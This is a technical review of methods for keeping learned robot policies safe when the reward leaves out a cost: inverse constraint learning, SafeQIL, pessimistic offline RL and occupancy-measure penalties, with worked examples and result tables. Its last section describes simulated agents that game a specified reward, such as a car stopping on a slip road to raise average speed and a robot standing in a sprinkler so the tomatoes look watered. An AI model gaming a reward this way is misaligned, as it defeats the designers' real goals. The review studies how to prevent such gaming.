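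The two methods also estimate future rewards differently. A Q-filter's critic estimates the value of the detour's first step as though the robot will soon cross the rug anyway. Zhang and colleagues train their estimate on the returns the expert actually received, so it reflects the value of that step as part of a completed detour.

The method only modifies the expert's actions, so it explores behaviour close to the demonstrations. It would probably detect a rug if the demonstrator walked along its edge, but it could miss one that the demonstrator avoided by going through another room.

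In the simplest test, the researchers specified that a simulated robot had to stay in front of a line, and the program estimated the line's position from one demonstration. Using the KKT conditions without any imagined behaviour, it estimated −2.98 for a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah and −2.05 for the Ant, where the true position was −3.

They then tested the full method in four mazes with obstacles of unknown shape. They scored each result by dividing the area where the true and predicted obstacles overlapped by the area covered by either. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and an earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43, even though ICSDICE also learned from recordings that could include violations.

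The third test used five walking tasks with hidden limits. The table gives the number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the final policy broke the limit. The last column shows how often the stretches presumed forbidden actually contained a violation of the true limit.

| Task and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Suspected stretches with a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 100% |
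| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 100% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 92% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 95% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100% |

The high percentages in the last column are less impressive for some tasks than others. The Walker broke its limit in 74% of its comparison data, so almost any unusual behaviour would have been a violation. The Ant's speed limit is a better test, because the Ant broke it in only 23% of its comparison data but in 85% of the suspected states. Both speed limits also suit the method especially well, because the reward directly favoured speed and nearly every way of increasing the reward involved going too fast.

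HalfCheetah's constraint limited its position, which takes time to change. None of the suspected stretches violated the limit at the first step, but 83% had done so by the last step, so comparing single actions would have missed these violations.

Combining the imagined violations with the KKT conditions reduces the errors that each produces alone. With only the imagined violations, the network marked everything in the comparison data as forbidden and the robots made little progress, while with only the KKT conditions it was too permissive on four of the five tasks. The researchers trained the constraint network without unsafe recordings, but they used such recordings to train the final policies, after removing the parts the network marked as forbidden. The results therefore do not yet show that the whole process can work from safe demonstrations alone.

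### Where failure becomes unavoidable

Even a perfect learner may recover a different rule from the one the demonstrator had in mind. A driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree also avoids being 2 metres from it at high speed, because by then no steering or braking would help. The failure set is the set of states in which the car has hit the tree. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which the car cannot avoid hitting it.

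Qadri and colleagues prove that constraint learning recovers the tube. A competent driver who must never enter the failure set never enters the tube either, since that would lead to a crash. Forbidding the tree and forbidding the tube therefore result in the same best driving, and safe demonstrations cannot show which of the two the driver had in mind. In the idealised version of the method, the learned cost of a state s is

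ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. An unconstrained learner sometimes enters the tube and the expert never does, so the cost there is infinite. The proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally. Demonstrations of many different tasks come closer to this than demonstrations of one.

The size of the tube depends on what the demonstrator's vehicle can do. At 2 metres per second, a robot that can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop. One with brakes four times as strong needs half a metre. If the robot with weak brakes provides the demonstrations, the learned constraint forbids moving towards a wall at that speed from less than 2 metres away. A robot with strong brakes that obeyed this constraint would brake much earlier than necessary.

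Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving around a circular obstacle, one with about twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. They trained a constraint for each car on about 200 tasks. Both constraints resembled the tubes that the researchers had calculated from the cars' dynamics, and the forbidden region was larger for the less agile car. For a very agile robot, the tube is hardly larger than the obstacle. Many earlier experiments used agile robots, which Qadri and colleagues think is why researchers assumed that these methods recover the original rule.

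A constraint learned from a very agile robot also works for a less agile one if the second robot plans ahead. In the braking example, the less agile robot would learn to stay half a metre from the wall when moving at 2 metres per second, and by planning it would find that it has to start braking 2 metres from the wall. If it only checked whether its next step was permitted, it would brake too late.

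Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint learned from a moderately agile car to make a sluggish one too cautious. This does not seem to follow if, as they assume, the sluggish car's tube contains the moderately agile car's tube. Any route on which the sluggish car can stay safe is outside its own tube, and so outside the smaller one.

The tube is more useful than the original rule for some purposes, such as training a safety filter, which changes a controller's commands only when they would lead to danger. The filter has to intervene before failure becomes unavoidable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) trains such a filter using the learned constraint. A simulated car with this filter collided in 1.8% of trials, compared with 0.3% for a filter trained on correct safety labels. For a small drone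 with more complicated dynamics, the figures were 17.1% and 1.5%.

In one of their simpler tests, the robot could stop instantly, so the learned constraint should have forbidden only the obstacle itself. Because the demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, with too little coverage elsewhere, the constraint also ruled out the empty space farther away.

### What the methods take for granted

| Method | Reward behind the demonstrations | Demonstrators | Also needed |
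|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Known | Near-optimal within a hard limit | A simulator |
| Kim and colleagues | Known for every task | Safe | A simulator, and candidate constraints that include the true one |
| Lindner and colleagues | Not needed | Safe, and for high reward also varied and near-optimal | Features that determine the costs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Known | Near-optimal | A model that is accurate near the demonstrations |

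Clumsy demonstrators cause the most trouble for counterfactual KKT, because it treats any better-scoring alternative as possibly forbidden. Given Papadopoulos and Vouros's keyboard recordings of a human demonstrator, it would tend to forbid smoother steering as well as routes closer to the hazards, leaving the robot as jerky as the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not measure this problem, because their demonstrations came from computed controllers. Constraint-learning methods also did poorly in Papadopoulos and Vouros's comparison, which used the keyboard recordings.

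*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives much the same reason as Gaurav and colleagues for assuming a known reward: different combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations. A designer can supply R~, the reward they wrote, but the demonstrator may have been pursuing a different one. If the demonstrator went around the rug to enjoy the view, for example, these methods would learn that crossing the rug is forbidden.

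An approximate reward can also cause problems. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward with a learned one, HalfCheetah broke its limit in 133.5 of 1,000 steps. The number fell to 51.1 when they also trained the learned reward to match the exact reward's gradients with respect to state and action. The KKT conditions depend on these gradients, so a reward model can predict the reward well and still lead to errors in the learned constraint.

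Finally, the network needs inputs that can express the rule. If it receives only the robot's coordinates, it can learn to avoid the patch of floor where the rug was during the demonstrations. After someone moves the rug, the robot will go around bare floor and may drive over the rug in its new place. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a robot that learned to keep its distance from a wall and then followed a new wall without collisions. Some rules depend on more than the robot's surroundings. In an example from *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the right constraint for merging onto a motorway depends on the traffic, the road and the weather. A network with no information about the weather cannot learn that drivers leave a larger gap in the rain.

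## Critics that mark down undemonstrated behaviour

A robot can stay off the rug without learning that rugs are forbidden, as long as its critic gives crossing the rug a low enough value. Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, lowers the critic's values in any state that looks unlike the demonstrations, without trying to recover the rule that the demonstrator followed. This deliberately makes the critic inaccurate for R~.

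### How SafeQIL trains its critic

SafeQIL builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that outscored the careful person in three of the four Safety Gymnasium tasks. It adds a discriminator, φ(s), which learns to output numbers near 1 for states from the demonstrations and near 0 for states from the robot's own practice. For each of the robot's own steps, the critic minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

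- Task error, with weight φ(s): ( Q(s,a) − [R~(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′)] )²
- Penalty error, with weight 1 − φ(s): ( Q(s,a) − [log φ(s) + γQ(s′,a′)] )²
- Cap error, with weight 1 − φ(s): ( max(Q(s,a), U(s)) − U(s) )²

The task error, which an ordinary critic minimises, dominates in familiar states. The penalty error replaces the task reward with log φ(s), which is 0 if φ(s) is 1 (the discriminator is certain that the state is a demonstrated one), −0.69 if φ(s) is 0.5, and −4.6 if φ(s) is 0.01.

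The cap, U(s), is the value of the demonstrator's action in the demonstrated state closest to s. The cap error is zero when the critic's value is below U(s) and grows as the value rises above it.

The critic also trains on the demonstrated steps, using R~ as the reward and the person's own next action in the target. The first step of a detour therefore gets the value of a completed detour, which it does not in a Q-filter.

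After entering an unfamiliar state, the robot earns the task reward again once it returns to familiar ones, so the critic assigns higher values to actions that lead back. Papadopoulos and Vouros wanted this because Anwar and colleagues' method can reject a whole trajectory over one doubtful step, which can make the robot too cautious.

### A cap at the fork

At the fork in the earlier example, the four-step shortcut over the rug is worth 6 under R~ and the seven-step detour is worth 3. One step into the shortcut, the robot is on the rug, where its position is worth 7. Suppose the closest demonstrated state is the fork, where the demonstrator's action is worth 3. A strict cap lowers the value of the rug position from 7 to 3. Stepping onto the rug is then worth 2, less than the detour's 3, so the robot takes the detour.

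SafeQIL's cap is softer because the critic's training balances it against other errors. The table shows the result for a critic that can fit every value exactly, without discounting or SAC's bonus for varied actions. It assumes that the two middle steps of the shortcut start on the rug, the last step starts on floor that the detour also crosses, and the discriminator classifies every demonstrated state with certainty.

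| φ on the rug | Penalty, log φ | Value of crossing with the penalty alone | Value of crossing with penalty and cap | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 3 |

The cap changes the decision only in the middle row. When the discriminator is nearly certain that the rug is unfamiliar, the penalty alone keeps the robot off it. When the discriminator is undecided, the robot crosses with or without the cap, and the penalty alone makes crossing slightly more attractive because −0.69 is milder than the usual −1 per step. Papadopoulos and Vouros assume that the penalty is never better than the task reward, but in a task with a reward of −1 per step, this is false wherever φ is above 0.37.

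The cap also depends on which state the program picks as the closest. If it matched the first position on the rug to the floor beside the goal, where the demonstrator's action is worth 9, the cap would have no effect. SafeQIL picks the closest state by cosine similarity, which checks whether two sets of sensor readings are in similar proportions. Papadopoulos and Vouros list this simple matching among the method's limitations.

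An earlier algorithm lowers values in a similar way for a different purpose. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, wanted to stop small errors from carrying a cloned policy away from the demonstrations. They set the value of an undemonstrated state to

V(s) = V(s_near) − λ·‖s − s_near‖

where s_near is the closest demonstrated state and λ sets how fast the value falls with distance. A robot that drifts off course then finds higher values back on the demonstrated path. Their justification is that a better state nearby would probably have appeared in the demonstrations. With a cautious demonstrator this is false under R~, since the rug is a better place to be and nobody went there. But it is true under R, so the algorithm would protect the rug for a reason its designers did not have in mind.

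### Safer, but not safe

Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL on 40 human demonstrations of each task. They compared it with an imitation learner and two constraint-learning methods, one by Anwar and colleagues and a variant of it called VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL reward / cost | Fall in cost compared with SAC | VICRL reward / cost | Imitation reward / cost |
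|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.27 / 34.22 | 30% | 21.87 / 62.97 | 7.17 / 44.80 |
| Circle | 27.06 / 29.28 | 92% | 26.29 / 5.49 | 11.89 / 33.95 |
| Button | −3.81 / 70.11 | 77% | −14.12 / 34.65 | 0.14 / 98.15 |
| Push | −0.62 / 57.20 | 77% | −9.05 / 55.80 | 0.76 / 87.97 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC in every task but never came near the person's cost of zero. In Goal, cost fell from 49.15 to 34.22 while reward fell from 27.47 to 5.27, less than half of the person's reward. SafeQIL lost about 1.5 points of reward for each unit of cost it avoided, so SAC still does better under the true reward unless a unit of cost outweighs 1.5 points of reward. In Circle, SafeQIL lost only 0.09 points per unit.

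The constraint-learning methods did worse than SAC in Goal. Anwar and colleagues' method had a cost of 62.60 in one configuration, close to VICRL's 62.97. But both methods train their policies with PPO, and PPO without any constraint had costs of 61 and 57 in the matching configurations, with similar or somewhat higher rewards. The learned constraints apparently had little effect on safety in this task. A second configuration of Anwar and colleagues' method lowered the cost to 42.80, but its reward was slightly negative and its cost varied greatly between runs.

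In the other three tasks, VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL. Papadopoulos and Vouros still prefer SafeQIL in Button and Push because VICRL's reward collapsed there. But SafeQIL's average reward was negative in both tasks. The reward in these tasks comes mostly from progress towards a target, so a car that never moved would have scored about zero.

The way the discriminator works may explain some of the lost reward. If it is perfectly trained, its output is

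φ(s) = ρ_demo(s) / ( ρ_demo(s) + ρ_learner(s) )

where ρ is how often the demonstrator or the learner visits the state. A robot that copied the demonstrator exactly would visit every state equally often, so φ would be 0.5 everywhere. Half the weight in the critic's training would then fall on the penalty, even in states where the robot was behaving perfectly. Training on the demonstrated steps partly offsets this.

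Another weakness of the comparison is that Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned every method using the cost, which the learner is supposed to do without. They chose settings that gave a good balance between reward and cost, some of them separately for each task. This is a fair way to compare algorithms on a benchmark, but a designer who had overlooked the rug could not tune the settings to protect it.

### Which parts matter

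Papadopoulos and Vouros also retrained SafeQIL on Goal with one part removed or changed at a time. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| No cap | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 |
| Cap not matched to a similar state | 3.74 ± 2.52 | 30.25 ± 19.10 |
| Value pulled to the cap from below as well | −10.62 ± 7.81 | 15.47 ± 8.67 |
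| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 |
| No training on demonstrated steps | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 |

Without the cap, the cost was slightly lower on average but varied much more between seeds. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the cap makes safety more consistent. The evidence is weak, because each version was run with only three seeds. If the costs are normally distributed, a difference in spread this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

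The penalty appears to matter more than the training on demonstrated steps. Removing the penalty raised the cost almost to that of SAC and lowered the reward. Removing the training on demonstrated steps gave the lowest cost in the table, but that version had stopped making progress on the task.

More demonstrations didn't reliably help. With 160 trajectories instead of 40, the reward in Goal doubled to 11.30, about the same as the person's, and the average cost stayed at 34. With 320, the reward fell to 6.64 and the cost rose to 43.91. In Push, the cost was 57 with 40 trajectories and 77 with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's habits changed over several days of recording, so similar states had conflicting caps. If so, a few consistent demonstrations may teach the constraint better than a large collection, at least with this way of matching states.

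### Good behaviour from a bad reward

SafeQIL practises while it learns, whereas offline reinforcement learning trains only on a fixed set of recordings. An offline critic can badly overestimate an action that the recordings hardly cover, and the learner cannot correct the error by trying the action. Offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, assigning low values where the data are thin. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the usual form, a penalty proportional to the uncertainty of the estimate. The policy then avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

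Marking down undemonstrated behaviour explains why the hopping robot in Li and colleagues' study stayed upright with rewards that were zero, random or negated. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained Markov decision process that nobody wrote down. Its budget is zero, and its cost is 1 for any state and action missing from the recordings and 0 for the rest. The constraint has the same form as a hard safety limit, but it rules out whatever is absent from the data instead of what someone has forbidden. It also covers all future steps, so a pessimistic learner plans to avoid states that are not in the recordings, whereas a behaviour clone may choose a recorded action that leads to them.

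Staying within the recorded data is useful only if all behaviour that fits within them is good. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if, for every reward function under consideration, the policy that earns the most specified reward while staying within the data has a true return at most ε below the best possible. The full definition also covers policies that are nearly optimal or that stray slightly from the data.

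If all ten demonstrators go around the rug, the data contain only the detour. The learner takes it whatever the reward, so ε is 0 and the bias is infinite. If two of the ten cross the rug, the data contain both routes, and crossing scores higher under R~. The true return is 1 for crossing and 3 for the detour, so ε is at least 2.

Informally, the theorem assumes that the recordings cover the best policy, the data have a positive bias, and the algorithm is pessimistic enough. The learned policy is then nearly optimal under the true reward and rarely leaves the data, even if trained on a wrong reward. The remaining error shrinks with more pessimism and more data. If the recordings contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy is safe with high probability.

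### When the recordings do not protect

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated walking robots, robot arms and Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table shows scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Recordings | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Behaviour clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
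| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, many policies from a training run | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

The first set of recordings has what Li and colleagues call a length bias. A recording ends when the hopper falls, so the longer ones show better hopping. A learner that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore learns to hop. The behaviour in the second set is more varied, so there are more ways to stay within the data. Some of them are poor, and the learner needs the reward to distinguish between them.

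HalfCheetah can't fall, and all its recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. With the wrong rewards, the learner did worse than a behavioural clone. Pessimism doesn't help the learner choose between the mediocre policy and the expert one, because both stay within the data. The same problem arises when a household's recordings include both careful and careless people.

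The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the algorithm. On recordings of a mediocre two-legged walker, ATAC scored between 73 and 77 with the wrong rewards, while CQL, another offline method, scored between 1 and 15. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) reports a similar contrast for cars approaching a crossing where pedestrians may be hidden from view. Using zeros as reward labels hurt the training of CQL and a related method much more than it hurt that of an algorithm called BPPO. According to the paper, this is because CQL builds each value on the estimate for the next step, so errors from the zeros can compound.

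*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tested how wrong labels affect a learner that controls blood glucose from patients' feedback. It replaced patients' preference labels with their negatives and found a significant deterioration only when every label was wrong. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause of this tolerance but does not isolate its effect. The learner may instead have been following the labels that were still correct.

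Li and colleagues' safety test comes closest to the problem of a cost missing from the reward. They took Safety Gymnasium recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour, deleted every step with a cost, and trained ATAC on the rest with the ordinary task reward. ATAC kept its cost within the limit on 9 of 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, which had access to the costs and trained on all the data, did so on 7. On the four Circle tasks, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

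Deleting the unsafe steps requires knowing which steps are unsafe. It also leaves in the data any reckless driving that led up to them, which may be part of the trouble in Circle. Recordings of a person who was careful throughout would have neither problem.

The protection can disappear if unsafe steps are left in the data. Before training the hopper and the walker with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final step of every fall. Otherwise, lying on the ground would have counted as a recorded state in which the robot could remain forever, and a learner that only tried to stay within the data would have had no incentive to keep the robot upright.

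### Penalties that fade and penalties that stay

Why the critic marks down the rug hardly matters while the recordings are fixed, but it determines whether the rug stays protected once the robot starts to practise. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) distinguishes two families of pessimistic algorithm. Uncertainty-aware algorithms subtract a penalty for how poorly the data determine a value, while proximal algorithms subtract one for how far the policy departs from the behaviour in the data.

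Uncertainty about an action shrinks as the data include more examples of it. Suppose the penalty for crossing the rug is 10/√n, where n is the number of crossings in the data, and the data include enough detours to make the detour's penalty negligible. After one crossing, the shortcut is worth 6 − 10, or −4, and the robot avoids it. After twelve, the penalty has fallen to 2.9 and the shortcut is worth 3.1, just above the detour's 3, so the robot crosses the rug from then on.

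Those twelve crossings can come from random exploration, another robot's recordings or a careless demonstrator. Each one confirms that the route is fast but provides no information about the dirt. This kind of pessimism therefore protects the rug only while the critic's estimate of how well crossing scores under R~ is uncertain.

The standard guarantee for pessimistic learning supports the same conclusion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Once the data cover crossing well, the guarantee implies that the learner will score about as highly under R~ as a robot that crosses.

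A proximal penalty does not depend on how much the critic knows. If crossing costs 4 points because the demonstrators never did it, the shortcut is worth 2 after one crossing and still worth 2 after a thousand. Buckman and colleagues use the penalty

α · TV(π, π_data) / (1 − γ)²

where TV measures how much the policy's choices differ from those in the data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap, and α sets the strength. They prove that when α is at least 1 − γ, the algorithm simply imitates. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), and at that strength the penalty for a complete departure is just as large, so no departure can pay.

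Buckman and colleagues consider it a limitation that proximal algorithms may never reach the optimal policy, even with unlimited data. They are right if the reward is correct. But if the reward R~ leaves out the rug, the optimal policy under R~ crosses the rug, and the same limitation keeps the robot off it.

The penalty lasts only if it compares the robot with the demonstrations alone. If engineers add the robot's own practice to the data, its rug crossings become part of π_data, and both the distance and the uncertainty shrink. In SafeQIL, practice has the opposite effect. The discriminator learns to tell practice from demonstrations, so more crossings give it more examples of unfamiliar states and are likely to make the rug look less familiar. Luo and colleagues start reinforcement learning from their marked-down values. If nothing maintains the markdown during practice, a robot that tries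 the rug will learn the rug's full value under R~.

SafeQIL marks down states, whereas many offline methods mark down actions. At the fork, for example, the robot is in a familiar state when it could turn towards the rug, and only the low value of the rug deters it. This works if careless behaviour leads to states that look different from those in the demonstrations. If a robot without a force sensor squeezes a glass too hard, the states may look the same as in a gentle demonstration until the glass breaks.

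### What the markdown costs

An undemonstrated route over bare floor is as unfamiliar to the critic as one over a rug. Suppose the bare-floor route also takes four steps and does no harm, so its true value is 6. If the critic marks it down to 2, the robot takes the seven-step detour instead and loses 3 points.

Buckman and colleagues prove a general result that explains why marking down can still be worthwhile. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy and Ĵ(π) the score that the learner maximises instead. If π* is the policy with the highest J, and π̂ the one with the highest Ĵ, then

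J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − max_π Ĵ(π) ] + max_π [ Ĵ(π) − J(π) ]

The bound has been applied to errors from limited data, but it holds for any score, including a return R~ that leaves out the constraint C. At the fork, the demonstrated route scores 3. R~ scores crossing at 6, which overestimates its true value of 1 by 5. The bound is therefore (3 − 6) + 5 = 2, exactly what the robot loses by crossing. Subtracting 5 from the score of every undemonstrated route removes the overestimate and reduces the bound to zero.

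On the bare floor, the same subtraction gives the shortcut a score of 1, and the bound is 6 − 3 = 3, which again equals the loss. One overestimated policy is enough to mislead the learner, but underestimates do no harm as long as a good policy keeps a high score. Demonstrations from a competent person usually supply such a policy.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on how many shortcuts are harmful. Suppose every undemonstrated shortcut leads by D under R~, a fraction p of them add an omitted cost ΔC, and the rest are harmless. Refusing them all is better than taking them all when

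p > D / ΔC

If a shortcut scores 3 points higher than the demonstrated behaviour, and the reward function omits a penalty of 5 for harm, marking down every shortcut is worthwhile only if more than 60% of them are harmful. If the missing penalty is 50, as it might be when the shortcut passes close to a person, the threshold falls to 6%. A critic that marks down everything undemonstrated therefore suits a robot working near people better than one alone in a warehouse, where most shortcuts save time without causing harm.

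Such a critic makes bad habits in the demonstrations hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner can pick up social biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a better reward will not easily correct them. If every demonstrator in the house drags the box along the wall and scratches the paint, adding a penalty for scratches to R~ does not stop the critic from marking down the open floor, because nobody has demonstrated that route. Unless the penalty outweighs the markdown, the robot will keep scratching the wall until somebody demonstrates another route.

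## Penalising distance from the demonstrator's behaviour

A designer can leave the critic accurate and still discourage the robot from crossing the rug, by charging the policy for behaving differently from the demonstrators. The learner then maximises

J(π,R~) − λ·D(π,π_base)

Here J(π,R~) is the expected return under the specified reward, and π_base is a base policy, usually a behaviour clone of the demonstrators. D measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the base policy's, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. A Q-filter turns off imitation wherever the critic rates another action above the demonstrator's. This penalty still applies there, so a slightly higher return under R~ is not enough to make the learner depart from the base policy.

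A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state it is

KL(π‖π_base) = Σ_a π(a|s)·log( π(a|s) / π_base(a|s) )

The penalty is zero when the two policies choose alike, and it becomes large when the learner often takes an action that the base policy rarely takes. At the fork, the shortcut over the rug scores 3 more than the detour under R~. Suppose the clone crosses the rug on 1% of trips because of small copying errors. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the clone's odds of crossing by exp(3/λ), so it crosses on 4% of trips if λ is 2, 17% if λ is 1 and 80% if λ is 0.5. The base policy stays fixed during practice, so the pull towards it does not fade.

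The right λ depends on the omitted cost, which the designer does not know.

### A reward that is right about ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a weight for the penalty from an assumption about how people write rewards. They argue that designers picture typical behaviour and choose a reward that correlates with what they want when people behave that way. For example, average speed looks like a sensible reward because, in ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes.

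Their definition uses the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and action:

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ)·E[ Σ γᵗ·1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

If J also includes the factor 1 − γ, it is simply the average reward over the occupancy measure. The specified reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, over states and actions drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure, is a positive number r:

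r = E_base[ (R~ − J(π_base,R~))/σ_R~ · (R − J(π_base,R))/σ_R ]

σ_R~ and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same states and actions. The definition allows R~ and R to differ by any amount where the base policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues speak of reward hacking when a policy trained on such a proxy ends up with a lower true return than the base policy.

They then prove a lower bound on the true gain:

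(J(π,R) − J(π_base,R))/σ_R ≥ (1/r)·[ (J(π,R~) − J(π_base,R~))/σ_R~ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the learner's occupancy measure. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically. If the learner does only half of what the base policy does, twice as often, χ² is 1, and if it does only a fifth, five times as often, χ² is 4. The bound also requires that the learner never do anything the base policy never does.

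If the correlation is 0.8 and the learner has gained one standard deviation of specified reward, the bound is 1.25 × (1 − 0.6·√χ²).

| χ² | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

At a divergence of 1, the true return must rise by at least half a standard deviation. At a divergence of 4, the bound is negative, so improvement is not guaranteed, although the policy may still be better than the base policy.

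The last column follows from a formula in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so beyond 2.78 some true reward with a correlation of 0.8 would make the learner worse than the demonstrators. Liu and colleagues train a policy directly against this worst case, and in five environments its worst-case return was higher than the penalty method's. Their guarantee needs the same support condition, because a true reward can be arbitrarily bad in places the base policy never visits.

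Rearranging the first bound gives a training objective, J(π,R~) − λ√χ², with the weight

λ = σ_R~·√(1 − r²)

If careful demonstrators never cross the rug, the omitted cost is zero in everything they do. R~ and R are then identical on their behaviour, so r is 1 and the formula gives a λ of 0. All the protection comes from the support condition, which the designer would have to enforce in some other way.

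The penalty matters more when the demonstrators behave differently from one another. Suppose six of ten demonstrators take the detour, two cross the rug, and two get lost and need fifteen steps. If we treat each route as a single action, the correlation is 0.84 and the formula gives a λ of 2.

| Route | Value under R~ | Value under R | Share of demonstrators | Share under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
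| Detour | 3 | 3 | 60% | 61% |
| Over the rug | 6 | 1 | 20% | 39% |
| Lost | −5 | −5 | 20% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the learner always crosses the rug and its true return is 1, the same as the demonstrators' average. With the penalty, its true return is 2.2. It no longer gets lost, but it crosses almost twice as often as the demonstrators did, because the objective has no term for the harm crossing does. Always taking the detour would give a true return of 3.

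The two lost demonstrators also make the bound apply. Without them there would be only two routes, which R~ and R rank in opposite order, and the correlation would be −1. The specified reward counts as a good proxy here because it correctly penalises clumsiness, even though it is wrong about the rug.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the bound is sometimes useless. They construct tasks in which a policy within the support improves on the base policy under both rewards, but no policy raises the bound above zero. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the objective helps in realistic tasks.

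### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The KL penalty at the fork compares the actions that two policies choose in a given state, while the chi-squared penalty compares how often they reach each state. The two penalties can differ greatly in long tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a program that doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the specified reward gives the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. A policy trained on this reward may give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures applies directly to those glucose levels because the base policy rarely lets them occur.

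Their proof that action penalties can fail uses a simpler case. A policy starts mostly in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one, which the specified reward wrongly favours. With γ at 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance per step of moving to the bad state, and the learner has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between those choices is only about 0.004, yet the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from 50% to 67%. With γ at 0.999, probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% produce the same shift with a tenth of the KL divergence.

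A designer could prevent this in any one task by raising the weight. But the theorem shows that, for any action penalty whose form and weight are fixed in advance, there is a task in which the penalised score rises while the true return falls below the base policy's. The difference disappears when the task is a single decision, such as a fork where the robot cannot switch routes.

### What the penalty achieved in simulation

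Calculating an occupancy measure exactly is impractical in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, much like SafeQIL's, to distinguish the learner's steps from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate μ_π/μ_base and subtract a multiple of this ratio from the reward at each step.

They tested the method on four control tasks. In the traffic task, the program controls some cars on a motorway and its slip road. The specified reward is average speed, but the true reward depends on commute time. Without a penalty, a controlled car stops permanently on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then never has to let anyone in, so average speed rises while the cars behind the stopped one wait. In the pandemic task, the program sets lockdown levels, and the specified reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes but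 also earns specified reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The table shows the median true return over five runs, with each penalty at its best weight. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Specified reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
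| Best action penalty | −1.29 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | −10.24 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

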